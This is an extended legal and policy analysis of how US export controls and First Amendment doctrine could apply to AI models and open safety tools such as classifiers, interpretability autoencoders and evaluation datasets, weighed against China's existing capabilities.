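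A military-intelligence user is an intelligence or reconnaissance organisation of the armed services, such as Russia's GRU. A military-intelligence use is narrower, because it involves making, operating or maintaining military equipment in support of such an organisation. The government would therefore have a stronger case if it argued that a hostile agency might use Fable 5 than if it argued that someone would build the model into a weapon.

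BIS reviews licence applications under this section with a presumption of denial, so Anthropic was unlikely to get a licence. Lutnick did not need to grant any, because he narrowed the requirement and then removed it.

The second power is 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), part of the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA). According to FindLaw's copy of the statute, Commerce can control "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security, including through interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is ...". But this power covers only technology the government has identified through a process set out earlier in the section, which involves several departments and a public comment period.

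### Whether a hosted model is subject to the EAR

The weights of both models were almost certainly subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Anthropic had not published them, and no other exclusion in Part 734 of the regulations obviously applies. Section 744.22(b) covers even EAR99 items, which are subject to the regulations but not listed on the Commerce Control List, so the Bureau of Industry and Security did not need a list entry for weights.

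The exclusion for published software seems unlikely to have protected Anthropic, although the Harvard Law Review suggests it might have. Hundreds of millions of people could use Fable 5, but none of them could obtain a copy or pass one on.

A better objection is that Lutnick restricted "models" and not weights. Mayer Brown notes that Commerce had never treated a model itself as controlled technology. To count as technology, a model would have to be information required for some other item, and Lutnick did not say which. The objection does not help Anthropic with the weights, because any sensible reading of "model" includes them, but it matters more for the running service, which is what customers lost.

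### Whether answering a prompt is an export

The dispute is mainly about what counts as a release. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.15 Release*, a release happens when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals technology or source code, or receives either in an exchange. When a Fable 5 user in Toronto types a question and gets an answer, the weights stay on the server and the user never sees them.

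BIS's view of online software favours Anthropic. The agency set it out in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on its website in June 2026. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to give BIS power over remote access. If BIS already had that power, much of the bill would be unnecessary.

The government's best reply is that developers abroad can use a model's answers to copy its abilities. In distillation, a developer sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has warned that Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, copied abilities from its models in this way. If enough answers make it possible to build a rough copy, the government can argue that a company selling unlimited answers is gradually transferring its technology.

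Harvard Law Review answers with a comparison to object code. A skilled engineer can often reconstruct something like the source code from a compiled program, yet the deemed-export rule exempts object code. The comparison helps only in part, because sending object code abroad is still an export. For users abroad, the simpler answer is that Anthropic sent them text, not the model.

Distillation is a good reason to restrict bulk access by a suspected rival laboratory, but not to treat a single question from an accountant in Toronto as an export of the whole model.

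Rozenshtein offers the government a different argument, which does not require the model itself to move. Some of its answers may be technology because they contain information needed to develop or use controlled items, such as cyberattack tools, and those answers do reach the user. Under section 744.22(b), an answer would not have to fall under an entry on the control list.

This theory fits the government's stated worry better than the distillation argument does, but it doesn't fit Lutnick's letter, which named the two models and did not mention any kind of answer. Most answers have nothing to do with controlled items, so the government would also have to show that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to separate the dangerous answers from the rest. That depends on the disputed facts about the bypass.

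The letter's legal basis was strongest for Anthropic's foreign employees who worked directly with the weights, because that kind of access probably does release technology. Covering these employees was also the least sensible part of the order because, as Rozenshtein points out, it could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

### Whether a military-intelligence rule supports a worldwide ban

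Section 744.22 concerns a short list of countries, but the letter applied to foreign persons of every nationality, including those in the United States. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS some factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but knows of no precedent for using that worry to require a licence for every foreign person, whatever the country or use.

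The government can argue that there was a risk of diversion. In his second letter, Lutnick wrote that the department had assessed "diversion risks". A GRU officer would hide his affiliation when opening an account and could easily rent a server in Norway. If Anthropic could not tell who its users were, any foreign account might belong to a hostile agency. Semafor had also reported American concern that one Mythos partner, apparently a South Korean telecommunications company, was too close to China.

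That argument is somewhat persuasive for a service open to anonymous users. It is much weaker for Mythos 5, whose few users Anthropic had chosen, and for Anthropic's own staff, whose identities it knew. Accepting it would also make the country list almost meaningless, because a hostile agency could pose as a customer of nearly any online product. The words "specific exports" suggest that BIS should identify particular transactions, and a ban on all transactions is hard to describe as specific.

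### Whether the government followed the required process

Four members of Congress, two from each party, put this question to Lutnick on 18 June. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026), contains twelve questions. They asked whether Commerce had completed the interagency and public notice process before treating the models as an emerging technology, and what evidence it had of a military-intelligence risk. They also asked whether other models had the same abilities, who could restore access, and whether other developers would receive similar letters. They requested answers by 26 June, which turned out to be the day of the partial clearance.

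According to S&P Global, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, testified at a House hearing in July that no interagency review had taken place and none was required. He said the State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications, but BIS does not necessarily consult them in the same way before sending an is-informed letter. He said the decision rested on the government's own assessment of the risk, and pointed to CAISI as the office that does such work.

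Kessler's answer is convincing for section 744.22(b), which says only that BIS may inform a company. But it does not address section 4817, where the interagency process comes before the letter because it determines which technologies Commerce may control. Unless an earlier process had already identified technology of this kind, the second power looks unavailable, leaving the military-intelligence rule as the order's only legal basis.

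A court could have settled some of these points. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its product on Fable 5. It sued in the federal court in Washington on 23 June to have the order cancelled, The Next Web (2026) reported. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) adds that Legion accused the government of exceeding its powers under ECRA and other statutes.

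Legion also invoked the Berman amendment's protection for "informational materials". According to Harvard Law Review, the EAR lack this protection. That is broadly right, but section 4817(b)(4) bars Commerce from using its power under section 4817 against anything the sanctions statute exempts. If Legion is right that a model counts as informational material, this is another reason the second power fails.

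No ruling in the case appears to have been reported by early December 2026. The government lifted the order a week after Legion sued, so it can argue that a judge has no order left to cancel. Legion could reply that Lutnick could send another letter at any time. Until a court decides, a company that receives such a letter has little guidance beyond BIS's old opinions and the example of Anthropic, which complied first and negotiated afterwards.

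### Safety tools before and after posting

Because section 744.22(b) does not reach published files, the government's power to stop a release by letter depends heavily on when the letter arrives.

Suppose BIS had written to OpenAI a month before the launch of Release A, its open classifier, while the company was still deciding whether to release the weights. The letter could have covered the weights because they were then private files in the United States. BIS would have needed to find a military-intelligence risk, which would not have been absurd, since a classifier that applies any written policy could help an agency sort intercepted messages. OpenAI would then have needed a licence to send the weights to a tester in London.

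It is much less clear that the letter could have stopped OpenAI from posting the weights publicly, because the EAR do not cover what the posting itself makes public. The exclusion for fundamental research might have applied even before the posting, if OpenAI intended to publish the classifier and was free to do so.

The government would say that a company holding such a letter is no longer free to publish, which is circular because the letter binds the company only if the file is already subject to the EAR. The definition of fundamental research also refers to restrictions that researchers have "accepted", and a company that objects to a letter has not accepted it. A judge might well agree with the developer, particularly given the constitutional limits on blocking publication, but a developer that published on that prediction would risk criminal penalties. Anthropic thought its order was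 unjustified and still obeyed it within hours, and most safety teams would probably do the same.

If the letter had arrived an hour after OpenAI posted the weights, section 744.22(b) would no longer have applied to them. The government might then have turned to section 4817, which does not mention published files. But that section provides for controls "under the Export Administration Regulations", which exclude published files until BIS amends them, and a letter to one company is not an amendment.

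OpenAI's position would be weaker if it had offered the classifier only as an online service. The weights would have stayed private, and under the theory behind the June letter, each output sent to a foreign user could count as an export. The distillation argument may even be stronger for the classifier than it was for Fable 5, because a classifier does one narrow job and a rival with enough of its outputs could probably train a reasonably good copy.

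Release C, the interpretability suite for a closed model, could remain exposed to a licence requirement indefinitely. OpenAI has kept its GPT-4 autoencoder private since 2024, and BIS could require a licence for it at any time if the agency found the necessary risk. BIS would have more difficulty defending that finding for the autoencoder than for the classifier, because an autoencoder is of little use to an intelligence agency without access to GPT-4's activations. If OpenAI posted the autoencoder, a BIS letter could no longer restrict that file, but it could still restrict GPT-4.

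Anthropic's 2026 method for turning activations into text is a harder case because it uses altered copies of the model. If Anthropic had applied it to Mythos 5, the order of 12 June would plausibly have covered the copies as versions of the named model. A separate sparse autoencoder would probably have fallen outside the order, since it is a different network and Lutnick did not name it. But foreign researchers at Anthropic could not have collected new activations from Mythos 5 until the clearance of 26 June, so the order could still have halted work on the autoencoder.

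Suppose a company posts a classifier on Monday under a licence that allows redistribution, and the letter from BIS arrives on Thursday, when thousands of people have downloaded the file and a site in Shanghai hosts a copy. The letter doesn't make the file subject to the EAR again. Even if it did, an individual notice would bind only the company that received it, not the people who already had copies. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, gives the practical reason open weights had escaped such controls, which is that nobody can contain them once they have spread.

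The company might take the page down anyway to avoid a dispute. The posted version would very probably still count as published, because the company had already made it available and other people could lawfully keep sharing it. This is less certain if the copies came from a leak, in which case a letter might still restrict what the company does with its own copies.

Even after a file is published, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can still send a letter under section 744.6 restricting the help the company gives a particular user. The bureau's 2021 rule, *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls*, confirmed that the section's limits cover published files. BIS could not use that power to make the company withdraw the file from everyone else.

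The government therefore has a strong reason to look at sensitive releases early, while the files are private and a letter can still restrict them. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary arrangement for developers to show officials a frontier model up to 30 days before release. Kessler told the House hearing that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't take part. Anthropic has promised to share its safeguards, including classifiers, as well as its models.

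Early review may also weaken the developer's claim to the fundamental research exclusion. Under a note to section 734.8, research that its authors voluntarily submit to the government for review before publication counts as "intended to be published" once they release it in line with the review "and any resulting controls". It is unclear whether a CAISI test of a new classifier is a review of this kind. A team that plans to publish its classifier should get this settled in writing before it hands over the file.

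## Changing the rules to cover public releases, and the legal limits

An is-informed letter does not apply to a file that is already public, so the US government would have to change the rules to restrict public safety artifacts in general. BIS could amend the EAR, or Congress could pass a law. BIS has already made such an amendment for one kind of file, computer files for making guns. The disputes over those files are the best indication of how courts would treat a similar rule for AI.

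### Amending the regulations

To control public releases, BIS would need to add an entry to the Commerce Control List and an exception to section 734.7 of the EAR. The entry alone would cover only private copies of a tool, because published files are outside the EAR whatever entry describes them. The exception alone would keep public copies subject to the EAR, but they would be EAR99, and most exports of them would need no licence. Together, the amendments could stop an open release. If the entry required a licence for China, a developer would presumably need one before posting the file on a site that people in China can use.

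BIS would also have to decide how to treat files already in circulation. If it removed the exclusion for safety classifiers without exempting old releases, OpenAI's open classifiers would become subject to the EAR, along with every existing copy. An American researcher who had downloaded one a year earlier might need a licence to email it to a colleague in Beijing. The change could also affect foreign tools, such as a copy of Mistral's Shieldstral on a server in Virginia, because the EAR apply to items located in the United States.

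### The exception for firearm files

Section 734.7(c) keeps certain gun-making files subject to the EAR after someone posts them online. According to the eCFR text, the file must be software or technology for producing a firearm, or its frame or receiver (the part that holds the firing mechanism), and the firearm must fall under one of four list entries. The file must also be in an electronic format "ready for insertion into" a 3D printer, a computer-controlled machine tool or similar equipment. The provision names two formats, AMF, which describes a three-dimensional shape, and G-code, which contains movement instructions for a machine.

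These conditions leave a good deal outside the exception. A printed manual on gunsmithing still counts as published, and a drawing that the user must convert before a machine can follow it probably does too. The narrow wording allows some evasion, but it also helps the government in court, because people remain free to explain and discuss the designs.

A similar exception for model weights would be much broader in practice. Users can run almost any weights file with standard software, so a "ready to use" condition would exclude very little. People also have no practical alternative to distributing weights electronically. In the 1990s, opponents of encryption controls printed source code in books, which they could export freely, but the weights of a classifier with 8 billion parameters would fill 1.6 million pages at 5,000 numbers to a page.

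The comparison with guns also fails because the files produce different things. BIS already controlled the firearm, and the exception covers files that can be used directly to make one. A safety classifier labels a message, and no list entry covers that. A working exploit in Release E, the hacking toolkit, is closer to a gun file because an attacker can run it without modification.

The dispute over gun files began in 2013, when Defense Distributed, a Texas company, posted files for a 3D-printable plastic pistol. The State Department, which then controlled such files under its arms rules, told the company to take them down. The company sued in 2015. In 2016, the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit refused to suspend the rules while the case continued. The judges gave more weight to national security than to the company's interest in posting the files, and they did not decide whether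 the files were speech.

In 2018 the State Department settled and agreed to let the company publish its files. Several states sued, and a judge in Seattle blocked the plan. In January 2020 the government moved most civilian firearms from the arms rules to the EAR. That move alone would have ended control of the files, because the EAR treats anything posted openly as published and doesn't control it, so BIS added section 734.7(c) at the same time to keep them controlled.

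The states argued that the new exception had gaps, and they persuaded a judge to block the transfer of the files. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for California and other western states, lifted that order in 2021, holding that Congress had barred the usual court review of such decisions. No appeals court appears to have ruled on whether section 734.7(c) itself violates the First Amendment.

### Limits in the Export Control Reform Act

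Section 4817 of the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), which the government cited in its June 2026 letter to Anthropic, deals with emerging and foundational technologies. Before the government identifies a technology under that section, it must consider three factors:

- the development of the technology in foreign countries
- the effect that controls may have on its development in the United States
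- how effective the controls would be in limiting its spread abroad

The foreign-development factor weighs against controlling safety tools, because Alibaba has already published interpretability tools for its own models and Mistral has published a safety classifier. The effect on US development is harder to measure, but a licence requirement would first affect American researchers who build on each other's open files. Cremean argues that many controls on AI software would be ineffective, and that agencies have mostly declined to impose them for this reason.

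Section 4817 requires interagency review and public comment. If the government then goes ahead with a control, the State Department must propose the same control to the relevant international groups, such as Wassenaar.

None of this would necessarily stop BIS. The government must consider the three factors, but they do not require a particular result. BIS can also add items to the control list under its general powers in section 4813, where the three factors do not apply. In early 2020, BIS used a temporary series of list entries to control a narrow kind of AI software, which trains neural networks to find objects in satellite and aerial images. That entry shows how specific a software control can be, since it named the task and several technical features and did not cover ordinary image-recognition software.

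ECRA also makes it difficult to challenge BIS rules in court. People normally challenge a federal rule under the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires agencies to take public comments and lets judges strike down unreasonable decisions. ECRA exempts BIS from both provisions, and the exemption was one basis for the Ninth Circuit's 2021 decision. A developer can still argue that BIS acted wholly outside its legal powers, but courts very rarely accept that argument. Cremean expects judges to uphold most export decisions.

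A rule covering public AI files in general would still be riskier for the government than a normal export rule. Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that recent Supreme Court decisions leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models. One obstacle is the major questions doctrine, which requires an agency to have clear permission from Congress before it decides a matter of great economic or political importance. Mark and Scher (2025) conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that, because of this doctrine, a licensing system for AI models would need a new statute.

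Their conclusion is plausible, but the export setting makes it less certain. Justice Kavanaugh wrote in 2025 that the Supreme Court had not applied the doctrine to national security or foreign policy. BIS could also cite section 734.7(c) as evidence that it already controls some public files. The government would have a reasonable chance of defending a narrow exception for a few dangerous tools, but a much worse chance of defending one for all model weights.

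### Bills in Congress

Congress could remove the doubt about BIS's powers by passing a statute. In January 2025, Senator Josh Hawley introduced a very broad bill, the Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act. According to Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race*, it would ban exporting any AI models to China or importing any from China, including open ones. It would also bar Americans from AI research with many Chinese institutions. The Senate sent the bill to committee, and it does not appear to have advanced since.

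Under such a law, OpenAI could hardly have released its classifiers openly, because anyone in China could download them. Just Security points out that developers would have to check their users' identities, which would end open access. The import ban could also stop an American researcher from using Alibaba's Qwen-Scope to study a Chinese model for hidden faults.

Other proposals are narrower. The ENFORCE Act of 2024 would have given the Commerce Department explicit power to control the export of AI systems that threaten national security. A House committee approved it by a large majority, but it never became law. The SAFE Research Act would have denied federal science funding to researchers who work with certain institutions in China and other rival states. The House put it into its annual defence bill in 2025, but negotiators left it out of the final version. The SAFE Research Act would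 have affected joint safety research more than the public release of a finished tool.

The Remote Access Security Act, which has passed only the House, would do little to restrict the use of a published file, because users can run it on their own machines.

### The main speech cases

The First Amendment, which forbids the government to abridge the freedom of speech, would still limit a statute. ECRA's restrictions on lawsuits probably don't prevent a developer from raising a First Amendment objection, because courts are reluctant to read a statute as barring constitutional claims.

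US appeals courts bind only the trial courts in their own region, so an older case's force depends on where it was decided and what happened afterwards.

| Case | Court and year | Result | Force today |
|---|---|---|---|
| *United States v. The Progressive* | Trial court, Wisconsin, 1979 | The judge blocked an article on how a hydrogen bomb works | Little; the government dropped the case after others published similar information |
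| *Karn v. Department of State* | Trial court, Washington DC, 1996 | The judge upheld a licence requirement for encryption code on a disk | Little; the appeals court sent the case back after the rules changed |
| *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* | Ninth Circuit, 1999 | Two of three judges struck down licensing of encryption source code | Not binding; the court withdrew the opinion and never replaced it |
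| *Junger v. Daley* | Sixth Circuit, 2000 | The First Amendment protects source code | Binding in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee |
| *Universal City Studios v. Corley* | Second Circuit, 2001 | Code is speech, but a judge could ban the posting of a program that unlocks DVDs | Binding in Connecticut, New York and Vermont |
| *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* | Third Circuit, 2026 | The First Amendment does not automatically protect code | Binding in Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania |

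*The Progressive* shows how much the government must prove before it can stop a written publication. The reporter, Howard Morland, had worked from unclassified sources and interviews. The judge accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, but thought it might help a medium-sized country build a hydrogen bomb sooner. He blocked publication because he found a risk of direct, immediate and irreparable harm. Few AI safety datasets contain anything comparable to the design of a hydrogen bomb.

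In *Karn*, the State Department let an engineer export a book containing encryption source code, but required a licence for the same code on a disk. The judge assumed the disk was speech but still upheld the requirement, because he accepted that the government cared about what the code could do and not about the ideas in it.

Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student in California, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle. The Ninth Circuit judges who ruled for him reasoned that cryptographers use source code to exchange ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. They objected to the licensing system because it gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline and provided no effective court review. The opinion expressly left open whether object code is speech, although Mark and Scher say the judges decided it was not.

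The full Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear *Bernstein*, which cancelled the first decision. The government then relaxed its encryption rules in January 2000, and the rehearing never produced a ruling. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all based in California, where the best-known case in their favour is therefore not binding.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, faced the same distinction as the engineer in *Karn*. Officials told him he could export a printed chapter containing encryption code but needed a licence to post the code online. The Sixth Circuit held that source code is protected speech because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It added that judges should also consider what the code does when deciding whether a restriction is lawful, and it sent the case back to the trial court to be reconsidered under the relaxed rules. *Junger* therefore does not rule out all licence requirements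 for source code.

### When courts treat code as speech

The 2026 case arose from a 2018 New Jersey law. *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026), an article from the *Richmond Journal of Law & Technology*, explains that the law made it a crime to give digital instructions for printing a gun to anyone who is not a licensed manufacturer. Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, argued that the law restricted speech.

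The Third Circuit rejected the challenge in February 2026 in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, an opinion by Krause (2026). The court declined to treat code as speech merely because people can read it. A challenger has to show that the particular code expresses something, which depends on what the code is and how people use it. The court refused to rehear the case in April, according to *Third Circuit won't revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions* (Knapp, 2026).

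*In Groundbreaking Decision, Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier to Regulating Distribution* (2026), from the gun-control organisation Everytown Law, reads the decision broadly. A narrower reading is safer, because a developer who can show that researchers use a file to communicate with each other could still win in the Third Circuit.

The losing side, Defense Distributed and Second Amendment Foundation (2026), has petitioned the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers communicative code "without more". They argue that the Third Circuit created a split with other appeals courts. Edwards (2026) reported in *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case* that the justices ordered New Jersey to respond. In late September, the justices had not decided whether to hear the case.

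The government can sometimes restrict a file even if it counts as speech. A rule aimed at the content of speech must pass strict scrutiny, which means the government needs a compelling reason and must use the least restrictive effective means. A rule aimed at something else, such as what a program does when it runs, usually faces intermediate scrutiny, which means the government needs an important reason and must not restrict much more speech than necessary. In *Corley*, the judges applied intermediate scrutiny because the ban targeted what the program did, and they ruled against the website that had posted the program.

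The Supreme Court also gave great weight to national security in 2025, when it upheld a law that forced TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or leave the US market. It applied intermediate scrutiny because Congress was worried about data collection. The government would surely cite that decision to defend a control on AI files.

Restrictions on direct help to a foreign group are easier to defend than restrictions on publication. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training and expert advice for listed terrorist organisations, even when the advice concerned peaceful methods. The justices stressed that people could still speak independently on the same subjects. The decision supports limits on tuning a classifier for a foreign intelligence service, but gives much less support to a ban on posting the classifier publicly.

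### Source code, datasets and weights

Source code for an interpretability tool is well protected under *Junger* because researchers read it to learn how a method works, and it often accompanies a paper. In the Third Circuit, the developer would need to prove that people use the code this way, which should not be hard if other scientists discuss and modify it. The exploit code in Release E is also readable, but a court could more easily accept a restriction on it because the program can do damage as soon as someone runs it.

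A written dataset has the strongest claim to First Amendment protection. Release D's virology questions are ordinary sentences addressed to readers, and storing them in a computer file does not change that. A general ban on publishing questions about virology would restrict speech based on its content. Officials who tried to block a single dataset before publication would probably have to meet a standard like the one in *The Progressive*.

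The government has narrower options for dangerous instructions. Federal law already makes it a crime to teach someone how to make a weapon of mass destruction if the teacher intends the information to be used in a violent federal crime, or knows that the recipient plans such a crime. The law requires such intent or knowledge, so it would not cover a laboratory that publishes test questions in good faith.

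Classifier weights are much harder to judge. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. *Securing the Weights* (Trevino and Nikolich, 2026) also argues against such protection for weights. People cannot read billions of numbers the way they read source code, and most users want the file only for what it does.

A developer could reply that a classifier contains editorial judgments. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a social media company's choices about which posts to show as a form of expression. *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (Paradis, 2024) builds on that ruling. *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence* (Barthold, 2026) applies the ruling to AI companies' choices about training data and guardrails.

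The editorial argument is stronger for some classifiers than for others. If a company trains a classifier to enforce its own view of hateful speech, the classifier applies the company's judgment. OpenAI's open classifiers apply whatever policy the user supplies, so most of the judgment is the user's. A court that accepted *Moody* as a guide might therefore protect older classifiers with a built-in policy but not newer ones that let the user supply it.

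Interpretability weights probably have a better claim to protection as speech than classifier weights. A sparse autoencoder is a scientific instrument, but its dictionary is also a set of findings about what another model represents. Google's researchers released the Gemma Scope 2 files so that others could examine those findings, a use the Third Circuit's test seems to favour. Any written labels for the features are plainly speech. But the same files can also steer a model, as Alibaba's Qwen Team demonstrated, so the government could say that it was restricting the steering.

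An American researcher could challenge an import restriction, such as a ban on downloading Qwen-Scope, under the First Amendment if a court accepted that the files are speech. The researcher would rely on Americans' right to receive information from abroad, which the Supreme Court recognised in 1965 when it struck down limits on the delivery of foreign communist mail. Alibaba itself has no First Amendment rights because it is a foreign company acting abroad.

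### Licensing weights with speech protections

Whether model weights are speech is legally unsettled. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) accepts that they may not be, but argues that the government should build First Amendment protections into any licensing system for them anyway.

Mark and Scher regard a licence requirement for open release as an administrative prior restraint, a system in which people need official permission before they publish. They write that courts can accept such a system if it has protections, which usually include clear standards, prompt decisions, access to a court, and a requirement that the government justify any refusal. The main precedent is *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about a state board that licensed films.

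Suppose Congress applied these conditions to safety classifiers. OpenAI would submit a new classifier, and officials would have, say, 30 days to answer. If they missed the deadline, OpenAI could publish. To refuse, they would have to show that the classifier met a published definition of dangerous ability, then quickly defend the refusal before a judge.

The present export system would not meet these conditions. ECRA bars ordinary court review of licence decisions, which was one of the faults the judges identified in *Bernstein*. BIS also reviews some applications under a presumption of denial, which puts the burden on the applicant. A list entry and a new exception to section 734.7 would therefore be vulnerable if a court decided that weights are speech. Congress would have to change ECRA's rules on court review to give developers the protections in the example.

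Clear standards are also missing from the administration's informal review of frontier models. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, reports that the government had not published its framework by October 2026, so it was unclear which models it covered. The Supreme Court held unanimously in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may not use threats to make private companies suppress speech. It would therefore not be a complete answer for officials to say that speech rules for licences do not apply because the arrangement is voluntary.

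Defenders of free speech can object that a licence requirement is unacceptable even with good procedures. If weights are speech in Paradis and Barthold's sense, a developer should not need permission, and the government should have to justify each restriction under strict scrutiny. Even a fair 30-day review would delay the repair of a faulty classifier. A small team might drop a release to avoid the paperwork, and then no judge would consider whether the restriction was justified.

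People who worry more about dangerous models have the opposite objection. If weights are only functional, as Trevino and Nikolich argue, the safeguards give developers procedural rights that the Constitution does not require. A short deadline could force officials to decide before they understand a model, and some of their evidence might be secret. If they wrongly approved a release, they could not reverse its effects once others had copied the weights. The government can also argue that the Supreme Court required fewer safeguards in 2002 for a permit system that did not consider what people wanted to say.

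Vagle's position still seems the better choice for safety tools. A system without safeguards would depend entirely on courts agreeing that weights are not speech, and one contrary ruling could invalidate it. The safeguards also carry less risk for a small classifier than for a frontier model, since a wrong approval is unlikely to do much harm. Congress could partly answer the other side's objection by letting developers post urgent fixes to an approved tool without a new application.

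## Deciding whether a restriction on safety tools is worth having

Even if a government can lawfully restrict public safety tools, it still needs a good reason to do so. The case for a restriction depends on four premises:

1. The tool gives a rival state something it lacks.
2. A control would keep the tool away from that state.
3. The rival's gain does more harm than its safer AI does good.
4. The cost to everyone else is acceptable.

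The first two premises are matters of probability, so a rough formula helps. Let *a* be the chance that the rival lacks the tool and could not soon make its own, and *b* the chance that a control would then keep it out. Let *G* be the harm from the rival's gain, *S* the benefit to everyone of the rival's AI being safer, and *C* the cost to other users. A restriction is worth having only if:

*a* × *b* × (*G* − *S*) > *C*

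Suppose *a* and *b* are both 30%. The control then makes a difference 9% of the time, so the net harm it prevents must be at least 11 times *C*, the burden that other users bear whether or not it works. If *S* is larger than *G*, the left side is negative, and the better the control works, the more damage it does. Nobody has measured these quantities, but there is useful evidence on each, mostly about China, the rival that US officials have mainly had in mind.

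### What Chinese developers already have

Chinese developers have their own safety classifiers. Alibaba's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of classifiers that handle 119 languages and dialects, the smallest with 0.6 billion parameters. Anyone can download them under the same Apache 2.0 licence that OpenAI used. One version checks an answer while a model is still writing it. The classifiers also have a "controversial" label for borderline content, which the operator can treat as safe (loose mode) or unsafe (strict mode).

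Alibaba compared its Qwen3Guard models with American classifiers using the F1 score, which combines the share of harmful messages caught with the share of warnings that are correct. On English prompts, the largest Qwen3Guard averaged 90.0, against 79.4 for Meta's Llama Guard 3 and 70.4 for the 9-billion-parameter version of Google's ShieldGemma. Alibaba got the 90.0 by taking the better of the model's two modes on each benchmark. With either mode held fixed, the average is about 86, barely ahead of the American classifier WildGuard (85.8) and behind PolyGuard-Qwen (87.0), which other researchers built on one of Alibaba's models.

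Other comparisons differ on the size of the gap. In the multilingual results in *OpenGuardrails* (2025), Qwen3Guard scores about 78 on model responses, and the best of the American classifiers listed scores 69.5. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), which presents another guard model, reports a score of 86.0 across languages for ShieldGemma, close to Qwen3Guard's best score of 87.1 and well above Qwen3Guard's score in strict mode. The safest reading is that the two countries' classifiers are roughly level, which is enough to undermine the first premise for ordinary classifiers.

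In 2025, OpenAI's open classifiers were more flexible than Qwen3Guard, which works from a fixed list of categories rather than the user's own policy. That lead was short, because Mistral's Shieldstral offered similar flexibility within a year.

American releases helped Alibaba, which tested its classifiers on public benchmarks that included one from OpenAI, though it labelled much of its training data with its own Qwen models. A control imposed several years ago might have slowed this work a little. But researchers at Peking University had published two of the benchmarks, so each country's releases helped the other.

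Google has a clearer lead in interpretability tools. According to *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Google's suites cover several points inside each layer of a model. Alibaba's Qwen-Scope covers only the residual stream (the running state that each layer passes to the next), and only in the base versions of Qwen3, before they learn to chat. For the chat versions, the same paper presents new autoencoders trained on a public collection of web text. Outsiders could therefore fill part of the gap without Alibaba's private data.

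An autoencoder works only on the model it was trained for. A Chinese laboratory can use the autoencoders in Gemma Scope 2 to study Google's Gemma, but not to study its own unreleased model. The useful part for the laboratory is Google's method, which is already in published papers.

Encryption is the best historical comparison. The United States restricted exports of strong encryption for most of the 1990s, and foreign companies made their own. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) counted 805 foreign products from 35 countries, up from 656 from 29 countries at the end of 1997. At least 167 used algorithms stronger than the old US standard, and the researchers judged the average quality of foreign products to be comparable with that of American ones. An industry group, Americans for Computer Privacy, paid for part of the research, and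 the count doesn't show how many people used the products.

### Whether a control would keep the tools away

The encryption controls probably had an effect, even though the survey makes them look useless. A 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the National Security Agency, summarised by Hoffman and colleagues, found that American software still dominated world markets and that the controls may have discouraged American companies from improving the security features of general-purpose software. A foreign government that wanted strong encryption could get it, while ordinary users kept using whatever came with their programs.

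If export controls covered safety classifiers, a well-funded Chinese laboratory would find or build one, while small companies that use whatever is free and easy to install would go without. That would be a failure for safety tools, though an intelligence agency that reads foreign messages might have called the same result a success for controls on encryption.

The government kept some control over encryption exports after it relaxed the rules in January 2000. The *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001), from the Bureau of Export Administration (later BIS), lists the remaining controls as a review before sale, reports after export, and licensing to screen sales of strong encryption to foreign governments, military organisations and "nations of concern". In effect, the government stopped trying to contain the technology and concentrated on particular customers.

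Controls on advanced chips have worked better, but their effect is limited. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that they limit the computing power available to Chinese companies. DeepSeek still produced highly competitive models, and developers can make up for scarce chips with more efficient algorithms. Wessner's *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* (2026) concludes that controls can delay China but cannot secure a lasting American lead. An essay in Just Security takes a similar view but adds that controls on chipmaking equipment still impose real costs.

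An article in Lawfare suggests that trying to deny chips to China may have sped up its progress. This is hard to test because nobody knows how fast Chinese laboratories would have advanced without the controls. Still, chips are easier to control than software, since very few factories can make advanced chips and anyone can copy a file. If chip controls only delay progress, controls on a downloadable classifier should cause a much shorter delay.

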